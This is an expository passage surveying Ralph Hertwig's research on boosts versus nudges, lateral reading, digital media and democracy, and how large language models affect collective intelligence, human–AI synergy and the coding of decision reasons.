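Interpreting medical statistics is one example of a lasting skill. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, a test detects 90% of cancers, and 9% of women without cancer also test positive. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is easier to work out with whole numbers. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of the 98 women with a positive result, or about 9%, have cancer.

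Presenting the numbers this way is a short-term boost, because it helps people only with the problem in front of them. In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught people to convert probabilities into whole numbers themselves. The trainees' performance had not dropped after 15 weeks, so the training counts as a long-term boost.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff acknowledge an exception to the test. If a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level for long enough, customers may form a habit that survives when the food moves back. In that case, they say, the nudge has turned into a boost.

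Self-nudging is harder to classify. It means changing one's own surroundings to make a goal easier to achieve, for example by putting snacks out of reach. The result of the test depends on whether one removes the arrangement or the teaching. If a housemate puts the snacks back on the counter, the person may start eating them again, so the arrangement is a nudge. But someone who has learned to self-nudge can still do it after the lesson ends, even in a different kitchen, so the teaching is a boost.

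### Two objections

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff argue that boosts respect people's autonomy more than nudges do. A boost needs the person's active cooperation, so its purpose has to be clear and anyone can decline it. A nudge such as a default affects people who do nothing, including those who never think about it.

One objection is that this moral difference is smaller than it looks. Sunstein wrote that "some of the best nudges are boosts", giving examples such as warnings, reminders and nutrition labels, which help people think. Many defaults are also public knowledge, and a boost can be compulsory, as when it is part of a school curriculum.

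Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept much of this, including that labels and reminders largely overlap with short-term boosts and that compulsory lessons limit students' autonomy. But they reply that people can know about a default without understanding how it changes their behavior. They add that no government fully controls how drug companies, doctors and patient groups present health statistics, so people need skills they can use where there are no official labels. This is a good practical reason to teach such skills, but it does not make labels less respectful of autonomy. The moral difference is clearest between a default that people don't notice and a course that they choose to take.

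The other objection applies to both nudges and boosts. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) argued that a focus on individuals had led behavioral public policy astray. The "i" stands for individual and the "s" for system. For example, teaching people to eat less sugar is an i-frame measure, while taxing sugary drinks is an s-frame one. Governments and companies that treat obesity or climate change as a matter of personal weakness can draw support away from systemic reforms.

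In *The real cause of our complicity*, Hertwig (2023) agreed with much of this criticism but thought it did not go far enough. He thought behavioral scientists had erred by focusing on individuals and also by dwelling on their irrationality and weaknesses. He added that taxes and mandates may be politically impossible, noting that very few countries made COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for their populations.

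His reply answers only part of the objection, because boosts are still aimed at individuals, even if they rest on a more favorable view of people. A food company might welcome a nutrition course because it doesn't require the company to change its products. Chater and Loewenstein argued that such measures hold back reform, but Newell and Greenwell (2023) judged their evidence to be limited and argued that individual measures can make reform easier.

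Hertwig does not present boosts as a replacement for regulation. In *The citizen choice architect in an ultra-processed world* (2023), he argues that highly engineered products and technologies make it necessary to rethink the line between public and private life and John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may use its power over people mainly to prevent harm to others.

Herzog and Hertwig take a similar position in their 2025 review of boosting. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills*, they want boosts to be part of a policy mix that includes incentives and regulation. Because reforms are often slow or controversial, people need ways to protect themselves in the meantime. The two researchers warn policymakers not to shift responsibility from companies to individuals. They also warn that boosting could increase inequality,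 because poorer people often have fewer resources for boosts that take time and effort.

Some boosts take little time. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff mention writing exercises that take a few minutes and training that takes a few hours. They do not claim that boosts work better than nudges, and they leave that question to experiments.

### Critical ignoring and lateral reading

In 2023, Kozyreva, Hertwig and colleagues proposed critical ignoring, which means choosing what to ignore online so that attention goes to trustworthy information. It is a form of deliberate ignorance because the choice is conscious, and teaching it is a boost because people can learn to do it well. One technique is to self-nudge by removing distracting apps from one's phone. Another is not to respond to people who post abuse to get attention.

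A third technique, lateral reading, helps people decide which sources to ignore. Many people judge an unfamiliar website by studying the site itself, although its owners control everything on it. Professional fact-checkers instead leave the page, search for the organization behind it and see what others say about it before deciding whether the page is worth their time. This outside check matters because people could otherwise use critical ignoring as an excuse to ignore every source they disagree with. Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig wrote in *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020) that such habits should become as automatic as washing one's hands.

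Oswald, Kozyreva, Herzog, Nickl and Hertwig tested lateral reading in *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026). They randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany to one of two training groups or a control group. One training taught lateral reading as a way to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones. The other taught people to search online for evidence about a specific claim.

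Both kinds of training improved people's judgments, but only slightly, and some of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Neither training appeared to backfire, and people in both training groups appeared to search for more information. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while the search training raised trust in trustworthy ones.

Two weeks later, all three groups judged better than before, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the trained groups and the control group. The trial therefore does not show that the training had a lasting benefit, but people did not necessarily forget what they had learned. Taking part may have made everyone more careful, or they may have improved with practice.

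Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) note in *Judging a text by its author* that people often need explicit instruction to assess sources critically. They combined 64 controlled experiments on four ways of teaching this, including lateral reading. In one classroom trial of lateral reading, the Digital Inquiry Group's *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, students across an urban school district became significantly better at judging online content.

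According to Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions*, short lessons on disinformation had no long-term effect on how well 459 Swedish students could tell credible from misleading news.

Searching can also do harm. In the five experiments of *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them. Oswald and colleagues saw no such harm from their search training. The contrast suggests that people need to know how to search and which results to trust, and that telling them to look something up is not enough.

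A boost helps only people who take it up. In *Self-Selection into Digital Literacy Interventions Against Misinformation*, Stock, Hertwig and Kozyreva (2026) are studying who chooses to be trained and whether having the choice makes the training work better. Their experiment, with 7,000 people in Germany and the United States, combines random assignment with a free choice of training.

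## Digital platforms and artificial intelligence

Platform algorithms select what every user sees, whereas training in online skills reaches only the people who take part. Hertwig's work on these algorithms goes back to a €148,000 planning grant that the Volkswagen Foundation gave him, Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Lorenz-Spreen for 2019–2020. The grant's title, as listed in Hertwig's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), begins "Controlling the Jekyll and Hyde of Artificial-Intelligence Assisted Information Architectures". Jekyll and Hyde refer to customization, which users may welcome, and manipulation through messages tailored to what a platform knows about each person.

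A larger grant from the same foundation, €1.44 million for 2021–2025, paid for research on how to rebalance human and algorithmic decision making online. Hertwig shared it with Herzog, Lewandowsky and the computer scientists Tina Eliassi-Rad and Awais Rashid. From 2019 he was also a principal investigator in Science of Intelligence, a €40 million research cluster in Berlin. In the cluster's project *The collective dynamics underlying personal and social information integration*, he, Ralf Kurvers and Pawel Romanczuk studied how people combine their own information with what they learn from others, a problem similar to the one people face when advice comes from an AI.

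### Digital media and democracy

In 2023 Lorenz-Spreen, Lisa Oswald, Lewandowsky and Hertwig published *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy*, which covered 496 articles. Digital media use tended to be associated with more political participation and more exposure to political information, often in autocracies and emerging democracies. It was also associated with lower political trust, more populism and more polarization, and these links were stronger in established democracies.

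Most of the articles reported only correlations, and far fewer used methods that can separate cause from effect. People who already distrust their government, for example, may turn to social media because they also distrust the established press. An experiment can rule this out, for example by paying randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a few weeks and comparing them with users who stay.

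In January 2026, on a podcast of the German weekly *Die Zeit*, Hertwig discussed whether the internet is destroying democracy. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Zerstört das Internet die Demokratie, Ralph Hertwig?*, he said that digital media make information easier to get and different perspectives visible, but that studies also link them to polarization, loss of trust in institutions, and the spread of hate and misinformation. He explained that the causes are hard to establish because platforms reveal little about their algorithms and researchers can hardly study a whole society under controlled conditions.

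### "Fractured Reality"

Hertwig sounded more alarmed in an interview for his institute's magazine, *Spotlight 2026*, calling the loss of a shared reality "one of the greatest threats to democratic societies". He and eleven co-authors wrote a report on this subject, which the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published in April 2026.

The report *Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2026) argues that because platforms sell advertising, their algorithms favor whatever keeps people watching. People are readily drawn to negative, emotional and conflict-laden content, and to information that confirms what they already believe. The algorithms therefore promote such content whether or not it is accurate, even if nobody at the company intends this. Eventually groups of users no longer agree on the basic facts they need to argue productively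 about politics.

False claims are only part of this problem. Scharfbillig and colleagues estimate that misinformation makes up roughly 1% to 10% of the news and civic content people see online, and 10% to 30% on contentious topics such as climate, health and the war in Ukraine. False beliefs are more common than one would expect from these figures. 47% of older adults, for example, hold misinformed beliefs about important health issues. This does not show that platforms cause the beliefs, since people also pick up false ideas offline. The researchers describe misinformation as both a cause and a symptom of wider problems, including inequality and distrust of institutions.

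They found only limited evidence that generative AI, which produces text, images and video, had changed the course of recent elections. They worry mainly that it makes persuasive content easy to produce. They cite an evaluation of 466,000 AI-generated claims in which greater persuasion was associated with lower factual accuracy.

The proposed remedies mostly concern companies and governments:

- taxes on digital advertising, to encourage platforms that live from subscriptions or donations
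- a right for users to choose who supplies the algorithm that sorts their feed
- less advertising income for people who spread clearly identified misinformation
- European platforms and computing infrastructure, so that owners outside the EU have less control over what Europeans see
- a large European research center for platform data, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN

The list also includes boosts such as lateral reading, but Scharfbillig and colleagues think no measure of this kind is enough while platforms depend on holding people's attention. This position is closer to Chater and Loewenstein's call for systemic reform than Hertwig's earlier defense of boosting was, although he shares it with eleven co-authors.

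The researchers argue that governments should act now under a standard they call "minimum viable evidence", testing ways to reduce a likely harm before research has firmly established that the harm exists. They reason that platforms change faster than research can follow and that companies withhold the data that would settle the question. Because these measures may burden companies and users for no benefit, the researchers want governments to monitor each one and revise it as evidence comes in. The report is a narrative review, in which experts select and interpret the literature without the fixed search rules of a systematic review. It is therefore a better guide to which measures are worth testing than to how large the harms are.

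### Language models and groups

Groups can often solve problems better than their members could alone, an ability called collective intelligence. Wikipedia is one example. In *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (2024), Jason Burton and 27 co-authors, with Hertwig as last author, considered how relying on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might affect this ability.

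According to the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, these models can translate and help with writing, which lets people join discussions that language would otherwise exclude them from. They can also speed up the search for ideas, bring useful facts into a debate, summarize opposing opinions and suggest wording that people might agree on.

One risk is that people stop contributing to shared stores of knowledge. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot has less reason to ask on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site where others could read the answer. If many people ask chatbots instead, knowledge that used to be public moves into private conversations with chatbots owned by a few companies.

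False consensus is another risk. Models learn from text on the internet, where minority views are often scarce, so their answers may leave these views out. Readers may conclude that nearly everyone agrees. People who privately disagree may keep quiet because they think they are alone, which makes the agreement look even stronger.

Burton and colleagues recommended that developers disclose the sources of their training data and submit to outside audits and monitoring. Disclosure would help outsiders see whose writing is missing from the data. Researchers would also have to track users over time to find out whether their opinions become more alike.

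The 2024 article bases its argument on existing research and does not test these effects. Later work supports parts of what it says about both benefits and risks. Among the benefits, GESDA's *Collective intelligence* counts the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, as a notable success. Participants write down their opinions on a question, and the system drafts a statement for the group. They then rate and criticize the draft, and the system revises it until the group is satisfied. This procedure offers some protection against false consensus, because people who disagree can object before the statement is taken to represent everyone. By contrast, an ordinary chatbot answer goes to one person, and nobody else can correct it.

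*Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, describes an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which AI agents in groups tended to side with the majority or with more intelligent agents. If people let such agents discuss a question for them, minority views could disappear during the discussion.

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) draw on research from linguistics, psychology and computer science to warn that large language models may standardize how people write and reason. The paper is an opinion article. Changes in writing style are also easier to detect than changes in thought, because people can use the same phrases and still disagree.

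### Human–AI synergy

Human–AI synergy measures whether a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. It is their joint performance minus the performance of whichever does better alone. Suppose a doctor alone gets 80% of diagnoses right, an AI alone gets 85%, and the doctor with the AI's advice gets 83%. The advice has helped the doctor, but the synergy is negative because the AI alone does better than the two together.

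In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 74 studies of people working with AI on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone where people were better than the AI to begin with, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Explanations of the AI's advice did not help overall.

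*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 studies. Berger and Herzog did the statistical analysis and wrote the first draft, and Hertwig helped with the concept, the investigation and the revisions. The paper's focus on learning is clearly related to decisions from experience. People who learn the probabilities in a task through repeated trials often judge better than people who only read a description, so experiments that don't let people learn may make them look less competent than they are.

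Most of the 74 studies gave participants little opportunity to learn. A typical study had a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten studies gave such feedback, and only three of these examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

The table shows the synergy that Berger and colleagues estimated, measured in Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary, so 0.3 means about a third of a standard deviation. A result is one comparison within a study, and most studies supplied several. The interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the model's assumptions.

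| Conditions | Results | Estimated synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Synergy was clearly negative when teams had explanations but no feedback. When they had both, the estimate was positive, but its interval includes zero, so such teams may do no better than the better partner alone. The difference between these two cases is more certain, with an estimate of 0.60 and a 97% probability of being above zero. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

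Berger and colleagues propose that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. Learning the correct answer after each decision lets people work out when to trust the explanations, which they could not otherwise check.

This account is plausible, but the analysis cannot prove it because no study randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or a weaker AI. The researchers checked the characteristics that Vaccaro's team had examined by adding them to their model one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. Those characteristics are therefore less likely to explain the results, but unrecorded differences still could. The 24 results with both feedback and explanations come from only four studies, on tasks such as predicting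 whether offenders would reoffend, classifying product reviews and labeling images.

The benefit of learning could also be larger than the table shows, because most studies reported only average performance, which mixes early mistakes with later, better decisions. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on individual decisions, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about its quality.

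It is uncertain whether any of this applies to chatbots. In nine of the ten studies with feedback, people classified or predicted something that had a known answer; the tenth was a study of translating computer code. People ask chatbots for advice on plans, essays and personal problems, where the right answer may become clear late or never. In Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), Herzog says that chatbots could help people learn by giving them personalized explanations and feedback. But he warns that a chatbot can be wrong, so its answers do not count as independent feedback. People who hand over mental work may also learn less or lose skills.

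Better AI also makes positive synergy harder to achieve. Most of the ten studies appeared before chatbots were widely used, and in the original meta-analysis, teams did worst when the AI was better than the person. As models improve, people have to recognize the remaining cases in which their own judgment is better, and they have fewer such cases to learn from.

### Finding the reasons behind choices

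Hertwig has also used language models as a research tool. As the argument over the priority heuristic showed, researchers often cannot tell from people's choices alone how they reached them. Researchers can ask people for their reasons, but someone then has to read and classify thousands of answers.

Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, used a language model to identify the reasons people gave for their choices. In a Berlin laboratory, 86 adults each chose between two lotteries in 20 problems, 16 of which came from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory. After each choice they wrote how and why they had made it, producing 1,720 texts with a median length of 27 words. The researchers had listed 47 possible reasons, such as preferring the lottery with the better minimum outcome, and checking every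 text for each reason required more than 80,000 judgments.

The researchers wrote each reason in words and also as a formal rule that picks one of the two lotteries. Before using any participant's text, they gave eight models a problem and a reason and asked which lottery the reason favored. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which anyone can download and run, was right in over 96% of cases. It then rated from 0 to 100 how likely each text was to contain each reason. The researchers told it to ignore any mention of the lottery the person had chosen, and they counted a reason as present if it scored at least 80.

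To check the results, they compared the identified reasons with the choices, since a person who uses a reason should choose the lottery it favors. In 95% of cases, the person chose the lottery that most of the identified reasons favored. This figure used a cutoff of 80, but any cutoff from 20 to 80 gave 95% or 96%. Only 2.4% of reasons favoring the rejected lottery scored above 50, compared with 37% of those favoring the chosen one.

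The 95% figure measures how well the reasons fit the choices, but it does not prove that the model found the reason that decided each choice. The model typically found seven reasons per choice, and several of them could favor the same lottery. Participants also explained their choices afterwards, as in Hertwig's first experiment on the Linda problem, so some may only have been justifying what they chose.

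The most common reasons included a lower chance of losing, a better minimum and a sure outcome. Comparing minimum gains is also the first step of the priority heuristic. Reasons varied far more between problems than between people. This fits the idea of ecological rationality, although the study did not test whether people's reasons led to good choices.

Fuławka and colleagues then compared their method with prospect theory. It rates a lottery by multiplying the subjective value v(x) of each payoff by a decision weight w(p) based on its probability, then adding up the results:

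V = Σ w(p) × v(x)

People tend to choose the lottery with the higher V. When the researchers fitted the theory to their data, doubling a gain raised its subjective value by only about 27%. In problems with both gains and losses, a loss counted 1.68 times as much as a gain of the same size. A 1% chance received a decision weight of about 5%, and a 90% chance received a weight of about 82%.

For the comparison, the researchers repeatedly set aside four of each person's 20 choices and predicted them from the rest of the data. Accuracy was well below 95% because they did not use the texts that went with those four choices. Predictions from the reasons people usually gave for a problem were right 76.3% of the time. Prospect theory reached 73.1% when fitted to the data and 74.8% with the parameter values Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992.

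This lead is small, and the reason-based method had the advantage of using what other people had written about the same problem, whereas prospect theory can also predict choices in a problem that nobody has seen before. The texts did not account for the lead, because reasons that the researchers inferred from choices alone predicted equally well when they grouped the data by problem. In other groupings, the texts improved accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points. Their clearer benefit was to narrow down the possible explanations. On average, predictions from the texts drew on the equivalent of about 25 reasons, compared with 40 for predictions from choices alone.

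Hertwig contributed to a 2026 tutorial on cognitive biases in language models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), other researchers applied the contrast between description and experience to 20 models. Using three pairs of gambles, they compared the models' choices with people's choices and with those with the highest average payoff. In people, much of the gap between choices from description and from experience comes from stopping after a few samples. A model given a ready-made history of outcomes does not decide when to stop, so a gap in its choices would need a different explanation.
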